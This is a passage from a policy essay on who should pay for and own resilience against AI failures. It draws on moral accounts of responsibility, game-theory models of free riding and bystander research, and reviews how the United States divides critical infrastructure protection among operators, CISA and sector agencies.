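| Developer | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Often not | Power, privilege |
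| Deployer | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Power, privilege |
| Operator | Heavily | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Power, interest |
| State | Heavily | Partly, by allowing it | A little | Yes | Yes | Power, collective ability |
| Citizens | A little, on neighbours | No | A little | Hardly | Yes | Interest, collective ability |

The accounts largely agree that the water company and the state are responsible, because residents depend on both, and both can help and belong to the community. The developer is a harder case because it helped create the danger and profits from it, but owns none of the water system and may be on another continent. Citizens have the most to lose but can do very little beyond storing water and complaining to the council.

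The gap between who caused a problem and who can best reduce it varies by task. If the task were to make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions, the developer would be both a source of the problem and the body best placed to reduce it, so there would be little dispute over who should do it. The gap is widest for absorbing a shock and recovering from it, because that work happens in places the developer doesn't control. These tasks are also the most likely to end up with no owner.

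Miller's refusal to rank the connections is philosophically sensible, since it's easy to think of cases in which any one of them should be outweighed by another. But without a ranking, it's hard to assign work. The developer can point out that the water company is better able to protect the pumps, the water company can reply that it didn't build the model, and both will be citing a respectable principle. Their dispute could still be unresolved when an attack comes, so someone with authority has to settle it. The philosophical accounts are useful for narrowing the choice, but they aren't enough to determine it.

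One sensible settlement would separate doing the work from paying for it. The water company would install and test the manual controls, because it can do this most effectively, and the developer and the software firm would contribute to the cost, because they add to the danger and can afford it. This gives each of Miller's considerations some weight without requiring a general ranking of them. But it needs a state that can collect the money, and one developer's fair share would be hard to calculate when attackers and water companies can both choose among many models.

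Simons and colleagues quote the political theorist Langdon Winner's observation that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. It is much cheaper to keep the old manual valves when the agent is installed than to put them back five years later, when the staff who knew how to use them have retired. So the companies that decide whether and how to introduce the agent also have a special reason to act early, even if the state later takes over the checking.

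### Does resilience let the makers of risk off the hook?

Many people distrust the word "resilience", with some reason. If AI companies create a danger and everyone else has to become resilient to it, the companies seem to have shifted the burden onto others. As Simons and colleagues put the objection, talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave those downstream to "adjust". They note that technology companies have used the word both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Their review of Microsoft's public documents found that the company's guidance on recommended use shifts responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

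The critique is older than the worry about AI. The political theorist David Chandler examined resilience as a style of government in *Resilience: The Governance of Complexity* (2014). As Simons and colleagues summarize him, theorists of complex systems came to treat failure as the main way to learn how a system works, and "failing better" became an aim of government. A government that only wants its towns to fail better has less reason to ask who made them likely to fail, or whether the towns had any say in it.

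Of the three accounts, Young's is the most open to this objection, because it makes the people who suffer from a problem partly responsible for solving it. Goodin's is the least open to it, because it assigns responsibility to whoever vulnerable people depend on, and so gives no support to a company that tells its customers to look after themselves.

The main reply is that prevention can fail no matter how fairly people assign the blame, for the reasons Bernardi and colleagues gave. Prevention also requires some foresight about what will go wrong. Simons and colleagues argue that people can build resilience without listing every failure in advance. For example, manual controls on the pumps would help whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a bad software update or a flood in the server room.

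This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it shows only that somebody should build resilience.

It does not show that the people at risk should pay for it, or that a government may demand less of developers because towns are better prepared. A company's own resilience also doesn't guarantee anyone else's. Simons and colleagues give the example of a recession-proof tobacco company, which manages its risks very well while selling something harmful. The software firm could come through an attack with its finances and reputation intact while the town's residents queue for water.

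Whether a resilience measure shifts the burden unfairly depends on what it replaces and who pays. Governments can reasonably ask households to keep a few days' drinking water, as many already do for storms, but it would be unfair to ask this because no one was willing to make the software firm or the water company pay for manual controls.

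## Why does each actor have reason to leave resilience to others?

A water company can accept that it should fit manual controls to its pumps and still put it off, because it would pay the whole bill while much of the benefit would go to the town's residents, the local hospital and the software firm whose product caused the trouble. The controls are partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from them without paying, so each has reason to let others pay.

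Mengesha argues that the costs of preparing for AI failures fall on whoever has to slow development, deploy a system more narrowly or keep staff and equipment on standby, while others share the benefits. Suppose a national drill would cost £1 million and save each of ten organisations £300,000 in expected losses. Together they would gain £2 million after paying for the drill, but any one that paid for it alone would lose £700,000.

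Competition also discourages companies from investing in resilience, because they earn more from speed and market share than from being able to absorb a shock. Mengesha notes that even writing down a plan has a drawback, since a company that commits to switching off a system under certain conditions has less flexibility in dealing with regulators and rivals. Warning systems also need constant upkeep. Without it, they stop giving useful warnings, and the money spent on them looks wasted.

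Some resilience is not a public good. A bank that keeps an offline copy of its accounts mainly protects itself, so it has good reason to pay for the copy. Actors have less reason to pay when much of the benefit goes to others, and this problem takes different forms depending on how one actor's effort affects the rest.

### When one volunteer would be enough

A task can go undone even when a single actor would gain by doing it alone. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. Any commuter could phone the authorities, but each may assume that another already has. Similarly, if twenty companies noticed that a popular AI agent was leaking passwords, each might assume that another had reported it.

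*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of *n* actors gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, *c*. They choose at the same time, without talking to one another.

Since the actors are all alike, suppose each does nothing with the same probability, *q*. An actor who reports the leak gets *b* − *c* for certain. An actor who does nothing gets *b* unless all the others do nothing too, so its expected gain is *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If reporting were the better choice, everyone would report, and then each could save the cost by staying quiet. If staying quiet were better, nobody would report, and then each would gain by reporting. The only stable value of *q* is therefore the one that makes the two choices equally good:

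*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that no one acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The results below assume that acting costs a fifth of what each actor gains.

| Number of actors | Chance that any given one acts | Chance that no one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

A single actor with nobody to rely on would always act. Adding more actors makes failure likelier, but never more than 20% likely here, because the formula approaches *c*/*b* as the group grows. The cost of acting matters more than the size of the group. If it rises to four fifths of the benefit, even two actors fail 64% of the time. (Drawing lots so that only one volunteer has to pay doesn't remove the problem. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that larger groups still fail more often.)

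Free riding doesn't make any actor better off, because each actor's expected gain is *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by doing the job itself.

The game has other stable outcomes, as Diekmann (1993) points out. In each, one actor does the job and the rest do nothing, but the group usually can't reach such an outcome without coordination. Naming an owner is a way to choose one. Once everybody knows who the owner is, the owner would rather act than leave the job undone, and nobody else needs to act. This works without fines if the owner gains more from the job than it costs. Otherwise, somebody also has to fund the owner.

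Real people are also keener to help than the game's hypothetical players. Bergstrom and colleagues put people in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member $10. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, to leave that member with as much as the helper. Only the first volunteer had to pay. Across sessions, between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible instant, apparently because they wanted to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the organisers announced who had paid.

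If each of twenty actors had a 15% chance of being this sort of volunteer, the chance of having none would be only about 4%. But Bergstrom and colleagues add that such volunteers can't make up for everyone else when a task needs nearly everyone to take part.

### When protection depends on the neighbours

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal asked whether an airline would choose to pay for baggage screening. Screening finds bombs in bags the airline checks in itself, but not in those transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta and reached the plane in transferred luggage.

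Two firms whose AI agents exchange data would face much the same choice. The numbers here come from *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002). An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of a direct attack that costs it 1,000. Protection costs 95 and removes that risk, but it doesn't stop damage spreading from the other firm, which has a 20% chance of happening if the other firm is unprotected. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

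| Expected cost to one firm | The other firm protects itself | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| It protects itself | 95 | 95 + 200 = 295 |
| It does not | 100 | 100 + (0.9 × 200) = 280 |

If the other firm protects itself, protection is worth buying because it costs 95 and prevents an expected loss of 100. If the other firm doesn't, protection is not worth buying because the firm's total expected cost is 295 with it and 280 without it. Protection then saves only 80, since a fifth of the time the loss from a direct attack would have come through the other firm anyway.

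There are therefore two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither firm can do better by changing its own choice. Either both protect themselves at a cost of 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. Both firms would much prefer the first outcome, but they can be stuck in the second without being foolish or selfish, because each is responding sensibly to what it expects the other to do.

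This happens whenever protection costs between 80 and 100. Below 80, each firm protects itself whatever its neighbour does, and above 100 neither does, even if each is certain the other will. At a price of 150, both firms would still be better off if both were protected (each would bear a cost of 150 instead of 280), but each would do better still by letting the other pay for protection and accepting its own risk of 100. A credible promise is therefore enough at a price of 95, but at 150 the firms need a subsidy or an enforced rule. Anyone proposing a voluntary agreement on AI security should know which case applies.

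At 95, a small incentive is enough to move the firms from the bad outcome to the good one. A fine of just over 15 for being unprotected would make protection the better choice for each firm whatever the other did, so neither would ever pay the fine. Alternatively, a government could give one firm a little over 15 to protect itself first, and the other would then follow at its own expense. In a larger group, protecting a few firms may be enough to lead the rest to protect themselves. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, show that, if each firm's protection helps all the others equally, the smallest group that can have this effect consists of the firms whose protection helps others most. For AI, these might be the big cloud companies, or the suppliers whose agents have access to thousands of customers' systems.

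Computer networks are a harder case than airlines, because a bomb explodes once but a virus can go on to infect every machine. In a network of ten computers with the same probabilities as before, protecting one computer is worth 100 to its owner if the other nine are protected, but only about 13 if none of them are. The second figure falls towards zero as the network grows.

Insurance and liability could in principle correct these incentives. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that an airline's insurer covers that airline's losses, whoever caused them, so it has little reason to reward the airline for protecting others. A single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to, because it would cover every airline's losses. Liability requires someone to trace the damage to its source, which took months of forensic work after the Lockerbie bombing. Tracing could be harder when several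 companies' AI agents have been passing instructions to one another.

### Three ways of combining effort

One actor is enough to resolve the volunteer's dilemma, while the baggage problem requires nearly all of them to act. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to describe three basic ways in which separate efforts add up, building on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In the total effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest link case, it depends on the lowest point, because attackers will come over there. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

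The sorting of AI measures in this table is a matter of judgement, and many real tasks are mixtures.

| Type | Examples in AI resilience | What tends to happen without an owner | Suitable owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Public reports of misbehaving AI, reserve staff for emergencies | Those with most to gain for their money do the work and the rest coast | A body that can charge everyone who benefits and pay whoever works most cheaply |
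| Weakest link | Screening DNA orders, securing connected networks | Everyone does as little as the least motivated | A regulator that sets a minimum, inspects, and helps those who can't afford it |
| Best shot | A method for tracing AI incidents, a vaccine | One actor does it, or each waits for another | One named body with a budget, which shares the results |

In Varian's model of total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it for less. A hospital might test an AI product thoroughly because its patients have much to lose, although the developer could have run the same tests for a tenth of the price. The actors also do too little in total, since each ignores what the others would gain. Letting them act in turn never helps and can make matters worse, because the first may be able to do nothing and leave the job to the next.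 A developer might be doing this when it announces early that resilience is the government's responsibility.

Weakest-link tasks get harder as more actors join, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone for whom the effort is very expensive. There is no point in one DNA company screening its orders twice as carefully if a buyer can go to a competitor that doesn't screen at all. Extra money should go to the actors doing the least, which can be politically awkward because it looks like rewarding neglect.

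The right liability rule differs too. When the outcome depends on total effort, Varian finds that a court can charge the whole loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. This fails when the outcome depends on the weakest link, because everyone must then make an effort, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to. A negligence rule works better in that case. The court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall short of it pay.

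One programme can need more than one kind of owner. Compiling a good list of dangerous DNA sequences is a best-shot task, which a single laboratory could do for the whole world. Getting every company to check its orders against the list is a weakest-link task, and the laboratory would probably be bad at it.

### What people do in experiments

The best-known evidence that people leave things to others is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom with people who were in fact recordings. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a severe seizure and begged for help. The students couldn't tell what anyone else was doing. The main comparison covered 52 women, each of whom believed either that she alone could hear the victim or that one or four others could too.

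| Other bystanders | Share who sought help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggest that when others are present, people feel less responsible, expect less of the blame, and can tell themselves that someone must already be helping.

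The victim's chance of getting help is nearly the same in a larger group, even though each bystander is less likely to respond. If five people each have a 31% chance of responding, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. The chance is 86% for two people at 62% each, and 85% for one person alone. But help comes later in a larger group. Darley and Latané calculate that by 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have responded in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. The experiment therefore supports the idea that each person holds back, but not the prediction of the volunteer's dilemma that larger groups fail more often.

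Findings from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. Lancaster University's summary of the research, *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes*, reports that somebody was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. A later review, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, adds that bystanders calm a fight more often when there are more of them and they coordinate. Unlike the students on the intercom, people in a street can see the danger and one another.

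Nobody knows how much preparation for AI failures is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this difficulty in climate experiments where a group avoids a catastrophe only if its members' contributions reach a threshold. Mengesha reports that cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. Mengesha argues that uncertainty makes each player doubt that the others will contribute, and proposes a public registry of crisis plans as a remedy.

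A second reason is uncertainty about how much resilience is needed. Suppose ten players each lose £50 if their group's contributions fall short of a target. If they know that the target is £100 and each is giving £10, anyone who holds back saves £10 but loses £50. Now suppose the target could be anywhere between £50 and £150, with equal probability. Holding back £10 then raises the chance of missing it by only 10 percentage points, which costs the player £5 on average. Each player now does better by keeping the money, even though each £10 contribution saves the group £50 on average. A hospital faces the same uncertainty if it doesn't know how many of its neighbours must be able to work without AI for the region to survive an outage.

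### From people to organisations

These experiments studied individuals, mostly strangers with seconds or minutes to decide. Companies and ministries have months to talk to one another, take legal advice and sign contracts, and fear of looking silly in front of an experimenter probably has little effect on their decisions. In some ways the economic models fit them better than they fit individuals, because a company compares costs and benefits explicitly and may get less of the satisfaction from helping that made some of Bergstrom and colleagues' volunteers so eager.

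But organisations often resemble the students on the intercom more than the crowd in the street. A company at one end of an AI supply chain may not know who is at the other end, let alone whether they have prepared. And when nobody holds a drill, there is no visible emergency to prompt anyone to act. If the bystander research applies to organisations at all, they might respond fairly well in a visible crisis but do badly at preparing for one.

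Infrastructure policy offers some support for this worry. Jackson recalls that after the September 11 attacks, scholars of critical infrastructure feared that businesses would hesitate to invest in protection because others might not, which is Kunreuther and Heal's bad equilibrium. Jackson expects the same of AI, and cites the CrowdStrike incident as an example of how one firm's error can spread through its customers. This expectation about firms' incentives is reasonable, but it does not measure how often firms act on them.

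### Does resilience pay for itself?

Jackson, who writes for the research organisation RAND, also gives the best reason to doubt that everyone will leave resilience to others. Countries tend to treat AI as a race to build the most advanced systems. Jackson argues that a longer contest follows, won by whoever gains the most from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that limits those losses well could overtake one that got the technology first, so it has a selfish reason to pay for resilience.

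Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Some invented figures show why so small an edge could matter. If AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 90, it keeps 10. The runner-up, with costs of 85.5, keeps 14.5. Even if the runner-up starts three years later, its total gain overtakes the leader's within ten years of the leader's start. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the leader keeps 90 and the runner-up 90.5, so the runner-up needs more than five centuries to catch up. The argument is therefore stronger the closer AI's harms come to its benefits.

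The simple public-good argument applies less to national governments than to individual companies. The benefits of resilience spread beyond any single water company, but most stay within one country's borders, so a national government can count nearly all of them as its own. Governments do not yet seem to see it this way. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies include measures against risk but do not treat national resilience as a source of advantage.

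Even a government that accepted the argument would have less reason to pay for things that help everyone, such as a method for tracing AI incidents that any country could copy. If it aims to outlast rivals, it might prefer to keep the method secret. The argument also treats a country as a single actor, but the health ministry would pay for the hospital drills out of its own budget, while much of the gain would go to the treasury years later as higher tax receipts. The ministry would therefore have the same reason to wait as the water company.

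## How does the United States divide infrastructure protection between operators and agencies?

American presidents have asked private companies since 1998 to help protect systems that everyone depends on, so the United States has had nearly thirty years to observe how often companies leave this work to others. Operators keep most of the responsibility for their own equipment. At least one federal agency helps each industry, and another agency coordinates that help.

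In November 2023 a hacking group with ties to Iran attacked a water system in Pennsylvania, forcing workers to stop pumping at one station and run the system by hand. Hinchman (2026) describes the attack in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Several kinds of organisation had some responsibility for the utility's security.

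### Sixteen sectors and their helpers

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition covers these systems regardless of who owns them, and private companies own most of them. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a sector lead agency, which US law calls a Sector Risk Management Agency. The list here follows the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

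| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, nuclear power |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation | Transportation, including pipelines |
| Department of Defense | Defence industry |
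| Department of Energy | Energy, including electricity, oil and gas |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Water and wastewater |

The Department of Homeland Security does its share of this mainly through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the eight sectors in the first row and also coordinates all 16. (AI has no sector of its own, though some people want to give it one. A developer would presumably belong to information technology, which includes software companies.)

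An operator is ultimately responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to its own assets. The lead agency studies the risks to the whole sector and offers advice. CISA provides free services, such as scanning an operator's network for weaknesses.

Each sector also has two councils, one made up of federal, state and local agencies and one that companies and trade associations organise themselves. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, where competitors warn one another about attacks. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's centre, told Congress that members run these centres and pay most of the costs. The centres therefore depend on their members staying interested. The food industry's centre opened in 2002, closed six years later for lack of active users, and did not return under that name until 2023.

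The Pennsylvania utility therefore had a lead agency, a national coordinator, two councils and its state government to turn to, but only its own workers could run the pumps.

### How presidents and Congress built the system

President Clinton set out the basic division in Presidential Decision Directive 63 of 1998. He gave each industry a lead agency, encouraged companies to set up the sharing centres, and told officials to avoid new regulation where they could. He also wanted every significant weakness gone within five years, an unrealistic deadline. A national coordinator became the first person responsible for overseeing all of this work. But in 2000 the Gilmore Commission, a panel that Congress created to study terrorism, found that the coordinator had too many other jobs and no authority over programmes or budgets.

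After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, and President Bush's budget requests for infrastructure protection rose from $2.6 billion for 2002 to $12.2 billion for 2004. Deciding what to protect was harder than getting the money. Officials asked the states to nominate important assets, and the national database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos.

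In 2013, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) shifted the emphasis from guarding particular assets to keeping services running through any kind of hazard. Congress created CISA in 2018. Section 9002 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 wrote the lead agencies' duties into law. Each agency must help its sector by supporting risk management, assessing risks, coordinating the sector, helping it share information, helping manage incidents and contributing to emergency planning, but these duties do not include the power to give orders.

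President Biden went further in April 2024, replacing PPD-21 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). He made CISA's director the national coordinator, told agencies to set minimum security requirements, and asked for a list of the organisations whose failure would do the most damage nationally.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of that memorandum, with a 180-day deadline. Hinchman says the administration had not publicly proposed any changes by May 2026. In August the memorandum was still under review and was no longer on the White House's public website, according to a GAO footnote quoted in Bureaucracy Times's *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026).

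Congress has written the definition of critical infrastructure, CISA and the lead agencies' duties into law, so these are the firm parts of the system in late 2026. Presidential directives list the sectors and assign an agency to each. The latest document assigning the sectors is under review, but the agencies carry on as before.

### What a lead agency can compel

The lead role gives an agency almost no power over operators. If a lead agency can compel them to act, it is usually because another law also makes it a regulator.

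CISA can order other federal agencies to fix their computers, but it can't order a bank or a dam operator to do the same. It can subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable system and then warn the owner. CISA regulated security at high-risk chemical plants until that programme lapsed in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. After the lapse, inspectors could only offer help that plants were free to decline.

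Congress tried to give CISA one broader power in 2022 by ordering a rule that would require operators in every sector to report serious cyberattacks. According to Bureaucracy Times, CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, then promised the rule for September.

Other federal agencies do impose binding requirements on companies, but one sector can have too many regulators while another has hardly any. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counts 117 regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private companies, issued by 37 federal agencies and covering only nine of the 16 sectors. Of these, 48 require companies to report incidents. Financial firms face up to 15 such regulations from eight bodies, depending on their business. Companies told GAO that filing similar reports with several agencies takes time away from dealing with the attack.

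#### Water

States must regularly inspect the equipment and operation of public water systems. In March 2023 the EPA, relying on a power it already had, announced that these inspections had to cover cybersecurity. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA was expanding an old rule without following the procedure for making a new one. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement that July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

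The objection had some merit, since an inspector who knows about pipes and chlorine may be a poor judge of a computer network. But losing the case left the EPA responsible for leading the sector, with few ways to compel anyone in it to act. At GAO's request, the EPA later reviewed its legal powers. Hinchman reports that the agency found no requirement for wastewater systems or some smaller drinking-water systems to assess their cyber risks, and significant limits on its authority to create one.

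The United States has more than 153,000 drinking-water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. Many are short of staff and money, and CISA's regional staff told GAO that failure to take basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, was a significant problem. Because the rules on clean water are compulsory, a manager who can afford only one repair will sensibly put water treatment ahead of cybersecurity.

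#### Electricity

Bulk electricity, meaning power stations and the high-voltage lines that connect them, once relied on voluntary standards too. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The industry still writes the standards through a non-profit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding.

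1. A team of specialists, mostly from the industry, drafts a standard, for example on who may log in to a control room's computers.
2. Power companies and other interested parties vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it.
3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject, but cannot write one itself.
4. Once the standard is in force, NERC and its regional partners inspect companies. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

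Electricity customers ultimately pay for NERC's work, and FERC approves its budget. FERC is not the sector's lead agency, which is the Department of Energy. (The energy secretary can give operators orders too, but only in a declared grid emergency.)

In electricity, the people who know how a grid works write the rules, and a public body decides whether they are good enough. This scheme suits a weakest-link problem, since one careless company can black out its neighbours. The scheme would be harder to copy for water, where a failure usually stays in one town and there are close to 170,000 systems to inspect.

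It can also be slow. After a cold spell in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas, staff at FERC and NERC recommended preparing plants for winter, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and over 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards came afterwards. Part of the power shortage began at gas wells and pipelines, which NERC's standards don't cover.

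### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Pipelines fall under two sectors, transportation and energy. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, locked the company's files and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution, which disrupted petrol supplies along the coast for nearly a week.

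The Department of Energy was the lead agency for the energy sector, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, had the power to regulate pipeline security. TSA had held that power for years without using it, because it preferred to work with companies on voluntary standards. During the crisis, the White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response. CISA, the national coordinator, learned of the attack from the FBI because the company had not contacted it.

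TSA then issued binding orders requiring pipeline companies to report incidents, name someone to deal with federal agencies on cybersecurity, and report the results of a risk assessment. TSA later proposed a permanent rule, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, it was still unfinished in July 2026, five years after the attack.

TSA could have required a second login check, which is a standard precaution, though nobody can show that earlier rules would have kept the attackers out. The case counts against the view that resilience mainly needs stronger laws, because TSA already had the authority to act but no clear duty to use it. The voluntary approach seemed adequate until petrol ran short.

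### How well have the lead agencies done?

The Congressional Research Service finds little rigorous evidence on whether these partnerships work. It cites a 2013 study that found that fewer than half of the sectors had a strong community of active companies. A 2011 study it also cites found that companies based their security spending mainly on their own costs and benefits, and that many operators thought the government would or should cover the wider losses from a terrorist attack. Economic models of free riding predict much the same behavior.

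In 2023, GAO examined the lead agencies' new legal duties. Agency officials complained that companies' participation was voluntary and that their agencies had little or no money set aside for these duties. Only the EPA had a procedure for checking whether its efforts worked. GAO also found that CISA had begun to help the other agencies but had set no milestones or timelines for finishing. A later GAO review of ransomware in four sectors made 11 recommendations to four agencies. One aim was to have the agencies find out how widely companies had adopted recommended security practices, which was fairly basic information they lacked.

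GAO next reviewed the assessments of AI risk that lead agencies had to complete for their sectors by January 2024. Every agency submitted one, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none fully covered six basic activities that an assessment needs. The table gives the status of that review's recommendation and of three from GAO's 2024 review of water.

| GAO's recommendation | Status in mid-2026 |
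|---|---|
| The EPA should assess risks to the water sector | Done in January 2025 |
| The EPA should adopt a cybersecurity strategy based on those risks | Done in January 2025 |
| The EPA should check whether its legal powers are sufficient | Done, and it found critical gaps |
| Homeland Security should improve its guidance for AI risk assessments | Not done, with completion expected in March 2027 |

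The EPA has completed an assessment, a plan and a legal review, three of the four things its auditor asked for, but these steps alone don't show whether utilities are safer. Hinchman says it is too early to know how far the EPA's work will improve the sector's preparedness, partly because it still depends on utilities choosing to take part.

### Changes since March 2025

On March 13, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the legal framework under which the government and industry councils met. Groups that advise the federal government normally have to hold open meetings. CIPAC exempted the joint councils, so a power company could tell officials about a weakness without revealing it to hackers. The councils could still meet without CIPAC, but companies had less assurance that what they said would stay private. The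 department also closed an advisory board on AI safety and security in the same decision.

The department took more than fifteen months to replace CIPAC. On July 1, 2026, it unveiled the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR-CI, as FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports. ANCHOR-CI consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the homeland security secretary through CISA's director, according to a notice that the Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026) summarises. Like CIPAC, it is a forum for discussion and advice, and its members can't require anything of one another.

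Five days after CIPAC ended, Trump signed the order that began the review of NSM-22. The same order made it federal policy that state and local governments, and individuals, should play a larger part in preparedness. There is a sensible case for this, because states already inspect water systems and local officials are more likely than federal ones to know which pumping station floods. But the order assigned the states no specific tasks. Earlier that month, the administration had also cancelled funding for the centre that shares warnings about cyberattacks with them, worth half the centre's budget for the rest of the year. Some states had previously told federal officials that they lacked the expertise to model how complex infrastructure might fail. Colonial's pipeline runs from Texas to New Jersey, so no single state could have looked after it.

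CISA has shrunk in the meantime. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that up to a third of its staff were expected to leave. According to Hinchman, the administration requested about 65% less for CISA's work with lead agencies and operators in fiscal year 2027 than in 2026. By October 2026 the agency was rebuilding, and *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a year-long schedule for reviewing its services. In November, the White House announced a "whole-of-government" effort to protect infrastructure, though it had left CISA out of its new AI task force, as Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

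CISA has fewer staff, so it has had to choose whom to help. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reports that the agency has picked about 100 vital companies for targeted talks. This could be a good use of a small staff, since Heal and Kunreuther's work on tipping suggests that other firms might follow if these companies improve their security. The talks would do less for a small water utility that can't afford protection.

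The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with one another or the government. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, refuses a long renewal without an amendment on government pressure over online speech. The latest extension runs out on December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

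The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He also said that CISA was sending fewer alerts.

### Industry sets up its own coordinator

In February 2026 nine large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit body that plans for crises affecting several sectors at once. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, attributes the move to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help. The alliance grew out of an older group of executives from finance, communications and energy, and aims to be a central point for this work, according to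 HSToday's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) Launches to Strengthen National Resilience*. It announced an expansion in September. HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) reports that a second industry body with a similar purpose launched in April, so two organisations already offer to coordinate across sectors.

The alliance is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of free riding. Big banks and power companies depend heavily on one another, and each has enough to lose that paying for joint planning makes sense. But none of the nine founders is a water company or a hospital. Members can prepare together for a crisis that starts in a small utility's control room, but they can't make the utility take basic security precautions.

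### Who has the duty, the authority, the money and a forum?

An owner, in the full sense, has all four. The entries here involve some judgement, especially for the states, which vary a great deal.

| Arrangement | Duty | Authority | Money | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, for its own network | Yes | Yes | Its own revenue | Its owners and any regulator |
| EPA, for water cybersecurity | Yes, to lead and assist | Little | Little | Congress, with GAO's help |
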